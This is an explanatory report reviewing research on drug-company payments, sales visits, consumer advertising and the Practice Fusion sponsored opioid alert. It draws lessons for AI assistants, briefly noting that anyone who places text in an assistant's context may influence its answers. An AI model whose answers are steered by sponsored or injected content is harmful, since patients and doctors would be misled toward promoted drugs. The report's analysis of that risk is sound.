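In Agha and Zeltzer's study, unlike the one by Carey and colleagues, paid doctors and their colleagues were already increasing their use of the drug before the payment. Agha and Zeltzer projected this earlier rise forward in a straight line, subtracted it, and found that growth sped up after the payment. This method relies on the assumption that use would otherwise have kept rising in a straight line, but the uptake of a new drug often follows a curve. However, the results barely changed when they allowed for local trends, and the effect on colleagues was slightly larger when they matched paid doctors with similar unpaid ones in the same region.

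It is also unclear how far the colleagues changed their minds. Only about a tenth of the increase came from patients who had taken no blood thinner in the previous year. In many of the other cases, a family doctor may have renewed a prescription the specialist had started, so the patient would still be taking the promoted drug, but only the specialist would have chosen it.

Agha and Zeltzer estimated that, in total, payments had raised prescriptions of these drugs by 23% over three years, with a quarter of the increase coming from colleagues of the paid doctors. Such totals depend heavily on the method. An earlier version of the paper, as cited by Carey and colleagues, reported effects of about 10% for small payments and 65% for large ones, well above the later figures.

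### More of the sponsor's drug

The first premise therefore holds for payments, at least in a modest form, since a payment and the contact that comes with it lead doctors to prescribe somewhat more of the company's drug. Whether this raises costs and whether it harms patients are separate questions, but discussions of the subject often conflate all three. The review by Mitchell and colleagues, for example, concluded that payments may harm patients, although most of the studies it counted were about which drugs doctors chose and what those drugs cost.

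Payments that increase prescriptions of one drug don't always reduce prescriptions of its rivals. In Agha and Zeltzer's data, doctors who received fees prescribed less of the rival new blood thinners, but meals slightly raised prescriptions of the rivals as well as the promoted drug. In both cases, more patients were put on blood thinners overall.

Payments from rival companies also do not necessarily cancel each other out. Carey and colleagues found that doctors who received payments for a drug usually received none for its competitors. Cancer medicine is a partial exception. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* found that a substantial minority of oncologists took money from every competing manufacturer in a class of drugs they commonly prescribed. It also found some evidence that these oncologists still prescribed differently from other oncologists,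 although the researchers called for more research on this.

### Higher cost

The evidence that payments raise spending is nearly as strong. In the study by Carey and colleagues, spending rose about four times as much in percentage terms as the number of patients, because the effect was concentrated in expensive drugs. The new blood thinners cost over $500 a month, many times the price of warfarin, the older alternative. Agha and Zeltzer estimated that payments had expanded the US market for the new drugs from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion.

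Some of the higher spending bought a real improvement, because the new blood thinners interact with fewer drugs than warfarin and do not require regular blood tests. Keeping patients on a brand when an equivalent generic costs less would be a clearer case of waste. Carey and colleagues looked for this in five major drugs that lost patent protection during their study, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Doctors who had received payments for the brand moved their patients to the generic at least as quickly as other doctors.

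This result is reassuring, but patent expiry may be a poor time to look for an effect of payments. Companies sharply reduce payments for a drug as its patent runs out, and pharmacists in many states can switch patients to the generic themselves. Engelberg and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that payments moved doctors from generics to brands. They used a doctor's distance from a company's headquarters as a stand-in for the likelihood of being paid. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and it remains unclear whether payments steer doctors away from generics.

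### Worse care

There is less evidence that patients are harmed, and it is more mixed. Carey and colleagues studied three classes of drug in which clinical trials report a common measure of success, such as the percentage by which a statin lowers cholesterol. They scored each drug on its measure and found that doctors did not move to weaker drugs after a payment. The data ruled out an average decline in effectiveness of more than 0.007 standard deviations, a tiny amount. They also found no meaningful improvement, which counts against the industry's claim that its visits teach doctors to prescribe better drugs.

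A score like this rates only the drug, so it would miss cases where a good drug is prescribed to someone who should not take it. That is a serious risk with blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. Agha and Zeltzer looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. After a meal, doctors gave blood thinners to about 1.7% more patients at low risk of bleeding and about 1.7% more patients at high risk. If the meals had made doctors better informed, they should have become more selective. Some of the new prescriptions may well have helped, however, because only about half of the patients who qualify for a blood thinner under the guidelines receive one.

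Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, tested for poor care more directly. They chose four situations in which guidelines advise against a cancer drug or a cheaper drug works as well, and counted how often Medicare patients received the non-recommended or more expensive drug. The table gives two comparisons. The first compares patients whose oncologist had received a payment from the drug's manufacturer in the past year with all other patients. The second compares patients of the same oncologist at times with and without a recent payment.

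| Prescription | Problem with it | Difference between paid and unpaid oncologists | Difference within the same oncologist (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment | Guidelines advise against it | +18.0 points | +7.4 points (2.5 to 12.2) |
| Drugs that boost white blood cells, with chemotherapy that rarely requires them | Guidelines advise against it | +5.5 points | +0.4 points (−0.3 to 1.1) |
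| Nab-paclitaxel instead of paclitaxel for breast or lung cancer | Costs more, with no added benefit | +7.8 points | +1.7 points (0.9 to 2.5) |
| A brand when a generic or near-identical version exists | Costs more | −4.8 points | +1.2 points (−6.0 to 8.5) |

Most of the apparent effect of payments disappears in the second comparison, which shows how much a simple comparison can exaggerate it. For denosumab, well over half of the 18-point gap came from differences between the doctors who received payments and those who did not. For the white-cell drugs and the brands, no clear effect remains.

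The denosumab result is still troubling. About one more patient in 14 received a drug that guidelines advise against, in a group where the median total of payments was $63. But the estimate is imprecise, because at least half of the oncologists had only one patient in that group and so add nothing to a comparison between patients of the same doctor.

None of this shows whether patients lived longer or felt better, but the economists whose cancer study Lupkin reported also examined deaths. They found that after a payment, doctors began treating patients who were already less likely to die, and that spending on cancer drugs rose without any improvement in survival.

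### Opioids

Prescribing more opioids raises the risk of dependence and overdose, whereas with most drugs a shift towards one brand may do patients no harm. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten US studies of payments and painkillers, nine of them on opioids. In all 38 comparisons of more and less exposure to marketing, prescribing, doses or spending were higher where exposure was greater. Another six comparisons concerned teaching hospitals that had restricted marketing, where prescribing tended to fall.

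The individual estimates vary widely. Hadland and colleagues found that doctors who received opioid-related payments in 2014 wrote 9.3% more opioid prescriptions the next year than doctors who didn't, and that each additional meal was associated with another 0.7%. Inoue and colleagues matched paid doctors with similar unpaid ones and found a larger gap, with paid doctors writing about 154 prescriptions a year and unpaid doctors about 130. Gharbia and colleagues pooled the two studies that measured spending in the same way and estimated an additional $4,785 per doctor per year, but the two results were so far apart that the average means little.

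The difference in prescribing rises steeply with the size of the payment. Zezza and Bachhuber found that doctors who received less than $45 prescribed about 650 more daily doses a year than matched doctors who received nothing. For those who received over $327, the difference was nearly 7,800. In a study by Hollander and colleagues, psychiatrists and neurologists with opioid-related gifts of $100 or more had 12.6 times the odds of falling into a higher prescribing group. A $100 gift is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Companies had probably found the few psychiatrists and neurologists who treat a lot of pain.

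Beilfuss and Linde dealt with this problem better by following the same doctors over time. At the average rate of contact, marketing raised prescriptions of patented opioids by 13.3% and of generic opioids by 3.6%. The generic increase is also worrying because the companies were promoting the patented products, so marketing seems to have made doctors more willing to prescribe opioids in general.

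Fleischman and colleagues came closest to measuring the risk to patients. They found that patients whose prescribers had received opioid-related payments had 27% higher odds of receiving a daily dose equivalent to at least 90 milligrams of morphine, a common threshold for high-dose treatment. Their study compared prescribers at a single point in time, so some of these patients may simply have been in worse pain.

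None of the ten studies measured overdoses, dependence or pain relief. Carey and colleagues cite separate research by Alpert and colleagues suggesting that marketing OxyContin to doctors played an important part in the rise in overdose deaths that began in the late 1990s. That research covers a whole marketing campaign that began long before Open Payments existed, so it can't show how much of the harm came from payments.

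## Sales visits to doctors and drug advertising to patients

Estimates of how payments affect doctors' prescribing usually include the effect of the sales pitch that came with the meal. The pitch is more relevant to AI assistants, because a language model can't receive gifts, but anyone who gets text into its context may influence what it writes. If drug promotion worked only through gifts, the evidence on payments would have little bearing on assistants. Assistants also speak directly to patients, as television commercials do.

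### What happens in a sales visit

*The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising* (Marquardt and Ryan, 2024) reports that most sales visits take place over a meal. In 2019, meals reached more doctors than any other kind of payment from drug and device companies in the United States. The companies bought doctors 9.4 million meals for $246 million, or about $26 each.

Drug companies collect or buy records of what each doctor prescribes and what kinds of patient the doctor treats, and they use these records to choose whom to visit. A representative can therefore arrive knowing whether the doctor already likes the drug, prefers a rival or has tried neither.

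A representative's claims may all be true and still give a lopsided picture, because the company decides which facts to promote and when. Marquardt and Ryan cite a study which found that visits to promote Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, increased after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed the drug's most prominent safety warning. In an older study, by contrast, a company's spending on promoting a drug fell to zero, mostly after researchers had published evidence of problems with it. Both decisions make commercial sense, but a doctor who relied on visits would hear good news about a drug sooner and more often than bad news.

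Free samples can also affect later prescriptions. A patient who does well on a free week of tablets has a reason to stay on that brand once it is no longer free.

### Two reviews of the research

*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviews 58 studies of what doctors prescribed after receiving information from drug companies through sales visits, sponsored meetings, journal advertisements, mailings and advertisements in prescribing software. It excludes studies of gifts and samples, so it is a better guide than the research on payments to how promotional information affects prescribing. It doesn't fully separate information from gifts, though, because many of the sales visits presumably included a free lunch.

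| What the studies measured | More, costlier or worse prescribing | No association | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often doctors prescribed the drug (51 studies) | 38 | 13 | None |
| Cost of prescribing (10 studies) | 5 | 4 | 1 found lower costs |
| Quality of prescribing (10 studies) | 5 | 4 | 1 found both better and worse prescribing |

Of the 29 studies that looked at sales visits, 17 found only increases in prescribing of the promoted drug, 6 had mixed results, 5 found no clear relationship and 1 did not test for one. None found that doctors prescribed less of the drug.

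There is less evidence on the quality of prescribing than on the quantity, and some of the measures of quality are debatable. One study found that family doctors who saw more representatives prescribed a wider range of drugs. The study counted this as a sign of lower quality because guidance at the time favoured a short list of familiar drugs. Another study is easier to interpret. It found that trainee doctors who attended a company's meeting were more likely than colleagues at the same hospital to prescribe its drug, both when it was appropriate for the patient and when it was not.

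Most of these studies could not rule out reverse causation. Twenty-four of the 58 compared doctors at a single point in time, and only two were randomised trials. Spurling and colleagues also asked drug companies for evidence, but only two of the 62 references the companies sent met the review's criteria, and the researchers had already found both. They found no evidence that company information improved prescribing overall, though they couldn't rule out occasional improvements, and advised doctors to avoid it as a precaution. That advice is reasonable only if doctors can learn about new drugs some other way.

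*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) updated this work with stricter criteria. It excluded trainees and impersonal promotion, such as journal advertisements, but included gifts and samples. In 15 of its 19 studies, contact with companies was consistently associated with more prescribing of the promoted drug, lower quality or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Combining six studies gave an odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50). If a drug made up 4% of a doctor's prescriptions in its class, that ratio would mean a rise to about 9.5%.

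The true effect of a visit is almost certainly smaller. Thirteen of the 19 studies again looked at a single point in time, and Brax and colleagues excluded econometric studies, which usually do the most to account for how companies choose which doctors to visit. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. None of the studies measured what happened to patients.

### When hospitals limited the visits

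Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres (hospitals tied to medical schools) restricted sales visits to their doctors. This allowed a better test, because the centre decided when the visits would change, rather than the company or the individual doctor.

In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) studied policies on sales visits at 19 academic medical centres in five states. They compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors under no such policy, using more than 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes. Like Carey and colleagues, they used the comparison doctors to subtract changes that affected everyone. If a drug's share of its class fell by three percentage points at a centre and by one point elsewhere, they would attribute two points of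 the fall to the policy.

Before the policies, the average promoted drug made up 19.3% of a doctor's prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or about 9% of that share. The share for drugs that companies were not promoting through visits rose by 0.84 points, from an average of 14.2%. The fall for promoted drugs was clear in six of the eight classes, including drugs for cholesterol, blood pressure and depression, but not for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics.

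The details of the policies seem to have mattered a great deal. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres that regulated gifts from representatives, restricted their access to the building and set out how they would enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centres whose policies lacked at least one of those elements.

This is good evidence that visits affect prescribing, though Larkin and colleagues called their finding an association. Centres strict enough to write enforcement into their policies might also have been encouraging cheaper prescribing in other ways. And because the most effective policies covered gifts as well as access, the study can't separate the effect of gifts such as meals from the effect of what sales representatives told doctors.

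It also does not show whether the change was good for patients. In an editorial on the study, reported by Psychiatric News (2017), Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley, who had earlier worked together on the study of sponsored meals, wrote that such policies may reduce what patients pay, but warned of the risks of restricting visits without replacing the education about new drugs that visits provide. This worry has some basis, since *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors took up new medicines more slowly where institutions or laws restricted marketing. Whether slower uptake is a loss depends on the medicine, because some new drugs are large improvements and others cost more than an old drug that works as well.

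### Whether doctors learn from the visits

Some research supports the industry's claim that its visits teach doctors something useful. *Informational Shocks, Off-Label Prescribing, and the Effects of Physician Detailing* (Shapiro, 2018) examined visits promoting Seroquel, an antipsychotic. Regulators had long suspected companies of using visits to promote off-label uses, meaning those the FDA has not approved, and companies had paid more than $12 billion since 2004 to settle such cases. Shapiro linked visits to the same doctors' patient charts over time and found that they had only a small effect on off-label prescriptions and, on balance, shifted prescribing towards approved uses.

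Huang and colleagues found that visits promoting a statin made doctors less likely to prescribe it to patients who should not take it. Agha and Zeltzer found no such selectivity with blood thinners.

These findings count in the industry's favour, but only to a limited extent. An approved use is not necessarily the best or cheapest treatment for the patient. Shapiro also notes that two favourable findings about Seroquel's side effects, compared with other treatments, emerged between 2001 and 2006. A company gains from telling doctors that its drug has milder side effects than rival drugs, so a drug whose side effects had turned out worse would be a harder test.

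Marquardt and Ryan set out to measure how much of the response to visits comes from learning. They model a doctor's inclination to prescribe a drug as the sum of three terms:

inclination = θD + μ(D) − ψσ²(D)

Here D is 1 if the doctor has had a visit and 0 if not, μ is how good the doctor believes the drug is for the patient, σ² is how uncertain the doctor is about that, and ψ is how much the doctor dislikes uncertainty. Teaching works through μ and σ². The term θ covers everything else a visit might do, such as building brand loyalty or making the brand seem prestigious.

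If visits mainly inform doctors, their effect should depend on each doctor's prior opinion of the drug and experience with it. Suppose a drug's true quality is 6 out of 10 and the representative describes it honestly but imprecisely. A doctor with little experience who had guessed 4 might move halfway, to 5. A doctor with long experience who also thought 4 would trust that experience more and move only to 4.4. An inexperienced doctor who had guessed 8 should come down to 7 and prescribe less. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the model's rule for updating beliefs. Each further visit should also have less effect, because the doctor has less left to learn.

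Marquardt and Ryan looked for these patterns in the promotion of eight new drugs, including treatments for diabetes and lung disease, between 2013 and 2019. To allow for companies' choice of doctors, they made use of the fact that doctors are less likely to receive visits around academic medical centres with strict conflict-of-interest rules. Most of what they found was the reverse of what learning predicts:

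- Doctors who had never prescribed the drug responded to visits, but there was no clear sign that they responded more than doctors who had.
- Doctors with more experience of the drug responded more strongly than those with less.
- Doctors who already prescribed it more than specialists would for similar patients also responded more strongly.
- Companies preferred to return to doctors they had already visited, and for all eight drugs they favoured doctors with more experience of the drug.

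The result doesn't show that doctors learn nothing. The term θ is a catch-all that would include a useful reminder as well as a friendly relationship. An experienced prescriber may also simply have more patients who suit the drug. Grennan and colleagues found a different pattern of targeting, in which companies promoting heart drugs visited doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less than average. In the abstract of the later journal version, Marquardt and Ryan are more cautious, reporting limited support for learning as the dominant mechanism without ruling it out.

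Still, if a company mainly wanted to teach doctors, it is hard to explain why it would keep visiting those who already know its drugs best. Visits provide some useful information, more for some drugs than for others, but much of their effect on sales seems to come from something else. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review that also covers online promotion, concludes that digital tools extend a company's reach but that the personal relationship with the representative remains the main influence. If so, promotional text alone may affect doctors less than a visit does.

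### Advertising to patients

Drug companies in the United States spent over $10 billion on advertising prescription drugs to the public in 2024, up from $6 billion in 2016, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. The article finds that these advertisements rarely give figures for a drug's benefits. They still lead people to see doctors, including some with untreated illnesses.

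The effect of advertising is hard to measure because companies advertise most where they expect demand. Shapiro therefore compared neighbouring places on either side of a border between television markets, where people have much the same weather, jobs and doctors but see different commercials. In *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (2022), Shapiro found that 10% more antidepressant advertising led to 0.3% more new prescriptions, worth $32 million, and then to less absence from work, worth about $770 million. Advertising did not affect prices, the use of generics, switching between drugs or the rate of adverse effects.

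The benefit is surprisingly large, at about $24 of recovered work for every dollar spent on new prescriptions. This could be right, since untreated depression keeps many people from working, but a ratio this high needs confirmation from other data. Absence from work is also only an indirect measure of health.

Shapiro (2018) used the same border method in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* and found that advertising one antidepressant also increased demand for its rivals, since the doctor may choose a different drug. Much of the benefit therefore goes to competitors, which is unusual in advertising and gives each company less reason to pay for it.

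The pattern is similar for statins, with more competition between brands. Sinkinson and Starc, whose study appears in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (2025), found that advertising heavily promoted statins moved patients between brands and increased the total number of people taking a statin. They concluded that the advertising could be cost-effective because statins prevent heart attacks and strokes cheaply.

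The economist Abby Alpert and a colleague make the best short case for drug advertising in their Schaeffer Center article. In their own research, about 70% of the additional drug use from advertising came from new prescriptions and 30% from patients taking their existing drugs more reliably. Use of unadvertised generic competitors also rose. But Alpert and colleagues also found that patients who started a drug after advertising were less likely to keep taking it, which suggests that some had not needed it.

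These studies suggest that drug advertising is not purely harmful. But they mostly concern conditions that often go untreated and have good drug treatments, so almost any prompt to see a doctor would help some people. They do not show that the advertised drug was the best choice for the patient, or that a commercial informs people better than a public health campaign. A drug with little advantage over its rivals could have an equally effective commercial. *Health Care Ramifications of Pervasive Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025), a review by the physician Richard Kravitz, finds that advertising raises requests, prescriptions and spending, but that the limited data on the quality of prescribing are mixed.

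Advertising to patients is also difficult to study separately from visits to doctors, because companies use them together. Dubois and Pakes (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Dynamic Equilibrium*, found that the two are strong complements, meaning each makes the other more worthwhile. For example, a patient may ask about a drug that a representative described to the doctor a week earlier.

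Alpert and colleagues' argument relies heavily on doctors and insurers being able to refuse unsuitable requests, though they acknowledge that doctors are themselves targets of promotion. This safeguard does not apply to products that people can buy without a prescription. INFORMS's *Ads for Prescription Smoking Cessation Drugs Help Reduce Smoking Rates* (2025) describes research in which advertising for prescription drugs reduced cigarette use, while advertising for over-the-counter nicotine products did not. The doctor's involvement may explain the difference, or the prescription drugs may just work better. Either way, OpenAI's advertising rules exclude prescription drugs but allow dietary supplements, which people can buy without approval from a doctor or insurer.

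### Patients who ask for a drug

A randomised trial provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a patient asks for a particular drug. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein, Feldman and colleagues sent trained actors posing as patients to 152 family doctors and general internists in three US cities. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected that a patient was an actor in only 13% of visits.

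The actors made 298 visits, describing major depression in about half and adjustment disorder in the rest. Adjustment disorder is a low mood after a stressful event, and the case for treating it with medication is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned each actor to ask for Paxil, a heavily advertised antidepressant, to ask about medication in general, or to ask for nothing.

| What the actor asked for | Antidepressant prescribed for major depression | Antidepressant prescribed for adjustment disorder |
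|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |

Requests made a large difference for both conditions. For adjustment disorder, asking for Paxil raised the prescribing rate from 10% to 55%. Each of the six groups had roughly 50 visits, so this is a change from about 5 prescriptions to about 27. With so few visits, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain it.

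A request for a brand also seems to have weakened the link between diagnosis and treatment. Doctors prescribed three times as often for major depression as for adjustment disorder when the actor made no request, and about twice as often when the actor made a general request. When the actor asked for Paxil by name, the two rates were nearly the same.

Doctors prescribed Paxil to many of the actors who asked for it by name. According to *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, two-thirds of the actors playing patients with adjustment disorder who asked for Paxil and received an antidepressant got Paxil. It also reports that no actor who described the same symptoms without making a request got the drug. Among actors playing patients with depression, 27% of those who asked for Paxil got it, compared with 3% of those who did not, according to The Scientist's *How to Fix Drug Ads*.

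Requests also reduced undertreatment. Kravitz and colleagues defined minimally acceptable first care for major depression as an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or a follow-up appointment within two weeks. Only 56% of the actors who asked for nothing received at least one of these, compared with 90% of those who named Paxil and 98% of those who asked about medication in general. A later analysis, described in *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006), found that doctors assessed depression more thoroughly after a general request than after a brand request or none, and were more likely to ask about suicide.

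Depressed patients therefore did best when they asked whether medicine might help, without naming a brand. Doctors did less for patients who asked for a specific brand, compared with those who asked generally, when treatment mattered most. They also prescribed more pills in response to brand requests when patients had the least need for treatment. A company selling the brand still benefits more when patients ask for it by name.

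The researchers in the trial told the actors what to ask for, so the trial did not test whether advertising leads people to make such requests. Not every study finds that it does. *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, a survey of people at risk of heart disease, found that brief exposure to advertisements made them more likely to say they would look for information, but no more likely to say they would talk to a doctor.

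Together, those two findings matter for assistants because people who see a drug advertisement often look for information next, and many now ask a chatbot. If the answer mentions only the advertised brand, they may ask a doctor for it by name. The company would then have influenced the prescription without paying, visiting or identifying the doctor. Prescribing rules would not prevent this, since the doctor would be responding to a sincere request from a patient. The trial also suggests that a good answer would describe the symptoms worth mentioning to a doctor and the kinds of treatment available, and leave the choice of brand for the appointment.

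### Visits from independent educators

Some health systems use sales-style visits to educate prescribers, a practice called academic detailing. A pharmacist, doctor or nurse with no product to sell meets prescribers individually or in small groups to discuss the evidence on a treatment. Like a good sales representative, the educator adapts the conversation to what each prescriber knows, believes and does, but the content comes from non-commercial sources.

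*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies of academic detailing programmes published between 2007 and 2022. In the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias, nearly all of them randomised trials, the share of patients on the targeted drugs moved by a median of 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction. Twenty-five of the 36 found a significant improvement in at least one aspect of prescribing. A 2007 review of 69 trials found a median change of 5.6 points.

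Results varied widely around the median. In Nepal, four monthly sessions of under half an hour raised adherence to guidelines on childhood diarrhoea by 48.5 points. In Britain, a seminar for general practices, combined with online training and data on local resistance, reduced antibiotic dispensing by 4.2%. In Boston, primary care doctors who met an opioid specialist and had other support followed prescribing guidelines much more often, but gave out just as many early refills.

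More than half of the 118 programmes combined the conversation with something else, such as reports to doctors on their own prescribing, so it is often unclear how much of the improvement came from the conversation. The reviewers also have an interest in the result, since some work for Alosa Health, a non-profit that runs academic detailing programmes, and the review began as a project for the Veterans Health Administration, which has a large programme of its own. But most of the best studies were randomised, which avoids the problem of companies choosing sympathetic doctors.

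The four-point change can't be compared directly with the 1.67 points that Larkin and colleagues found, because the two measure different things. But the four-point change does show that a short, well-adapted conversation can change what doctors prescribe when nobody present has anything to sell. Free lunches are therefore not the only persuasive part of a sales visit. An assistant adapts every answer to the person asking, so it could use the same technique for commercial or non-commercial purposes, depending largely on who chooses the evidence.

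## Sponsored software that advises doctors

Doctors also take advice from software, and in one well-documented case a drug company paid to shape that advice. Practice Fusion, founded in San Francisco in 2005, gave doctors a free, ad-supported system for keeping patients' records. The company says roughly 30,000 practices came to use it (Los Angeles Times, *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, 2020). The system could show doctors an alert during an appointment when a patient's record met certain conditions, for example to remind them that a test was overdue. Drug companies paid Practice Fusion to create alerts.

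In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking a kickback from an opioid maker for one of these alerts. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true. The opioid maker appears there only as "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020), but Purdue declined to confirm this.

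### How marketing staff shaped the alert

The two companies began talking in 2013. One early idea was to have the software check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before they started long-term opioid treatment, but the companies did not pursue it. By March 2015, the opioid maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered to help it reach patients who had never taken opioids and patients on short-acting opioids, which were less dangerous than extended-release opioids but less profitable for the opioid maker.

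Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that an alert would bring the opioid maker 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. They left these figures out of the written proposal and planned to discuss them in person. They also added a research study to the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

The opioid maker agreed to pay $959,700: $815,100 for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past data. The money came from its marketing department, whose staff also edited drafts of the alert. In January 2016, the opioid maker's director of electronic marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. A Practice Fusion sales manager replied with a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had little background in treating pain,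 approved the change.

The finished version went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain if a patient scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine entries, which listed opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids, on equal terms with physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist.

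This equal treatment went against medical advice. That March, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and to begin with short-acting opioids if they prescribed any. Staff at both companies read the guidelines but left these recommendations out of the alert. The opioid maker also rejected a plan to include warnings about addiction, according to the prosecutor quoted in *Health care software firm fined $145M in opioid scheme with drug companies* (Mann, 2020).

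The alert never named a brand, but the opioid maker had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it stood to gain most from any increase in their use. A reviewer looking for favouritism towards one brand would have found nothing, and would also find nothing if an AI assistant recommended a whole class of drugs because one company dominated that market.

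### The effect on prescribing

The alert ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, so the sponsor paid less than half a cent per appearance. In its first five months it reached 97,000 health care providers during 21 million patient visits.

The evidence that the alerts changed prescribing is much weaker. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but the document does not give the size of the difference. The comparison is also weak because the alerts depended on patients' pain, and doctors who treat more pain will prescribe more opioids anyway. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told its client that prescribing had shifted from short-acting to extended-release opioids since the launch. This is more suggestive, since public alarm about opioids was pushing doctors in the opposite direction.

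Prosecutors evidently believed the alerts had a large effect. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion promised to admit that the alerts had caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions", but only if it broke the agreement and failed to remedy the breach. The figure is therefore an allegation, and the agreement does not explain how prosecutors arrived at it.

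At the same December meeting, Practice Fusion reported that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any of the five drug groups it compared. Patients with the most stubborn pain tend to get the strongest drugs, so this does not show that the drugs failed, but it gave both companies a reason to review the menu. A lawyer for the opioid maker had reservations and considered pausing the programme, but it ran for another two years.

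### What the law forbade and what it might have allowed

Practice Fusion's crime was taking money for a recommendation. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it illegal to knowingly and wilfully accept payment for recommending treatment that a federal health programme may pay for. The law applies to software companies as well as doctors. Bad medical advice alone would not have broken it, but the departures from the guidelines mattered because they helped to show what the money was for.

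Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with violating the statute and conspiring to violate it, and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The company agreed to pay a total of $145 million: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the $959,700 it had received, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil claims were brought under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who cause the government to pay money on false grounds.

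The full sum covers more than one alert. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlement also covered alleged kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that Practice Fusion had obtained official certification for its software by deception. The company did not admit to any of these allegations. Mann reported that no executives would face prosecution, although the agreement itself protects only the company.

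The settlement still allowed Practice Fusion to sell sponsored alerts. The conditions, published in a stock market filing by its parent company, Allscripts (2020), are the nearest thing to an official description of an acceptable one:

- The sponsor's money could not come from a sales, marketing or brand budget.
- The sponsor could have no part in choosing the guideline, the wording or the conditions that triggered the alert, though it could check the result for safety and for consistency with the drug's approved label.
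- Practice Fusion could not sell an alert on the promise of higher drug sales or accept payments that depended on success.
- Medical experts and an outside oversight organisation had to review each alert before launch.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) barred the oversight organisation's own medical experts from having any financial connection to the sponsor.

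These conditions bound one company for a limited time, and both sides agreed that the settlement was not a precedent. Meeting them would not have guaranteed compliance with the statute. They also remove most of a drug company's reasons to pay, so few may want to sponsor software that meets them. In 2022 prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had broken the agreement by denying the oversight organisation adequate access to information and failing to replace it after it resigned. The company disputed this but paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

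In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications, and contrasted this with a marketing programme in which a banner ad could influence prescribing. The employee expected both to affect what doctors prescribed, but seems to have judged the legal risk correctly, since the criminal charges concerned the alert and not the banner ads.

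Some private contracts are stricter. Surescripts runs a network that carries electronic prescriptions. Its terms, as published by Elekta, restrict customers' use of ads and pop-ups to influence a prescriber's decision at the point of care.

### AI reference tools that sell drug ads

Nothing public suggests that today's AI tools for doctors sell their recommendations as Practice Fusion did, but some sell ads to drug companies. The largest of these is OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from medical literature and is free to health professionals registered in the United States. According to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, the company's content partners include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews.

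MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) reported that 757,000 clinicians had signed up for OpenEvidence in February and that they asked over 20 million questions a month, or about 26 each. The research firm Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026. Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $15 billion by October.

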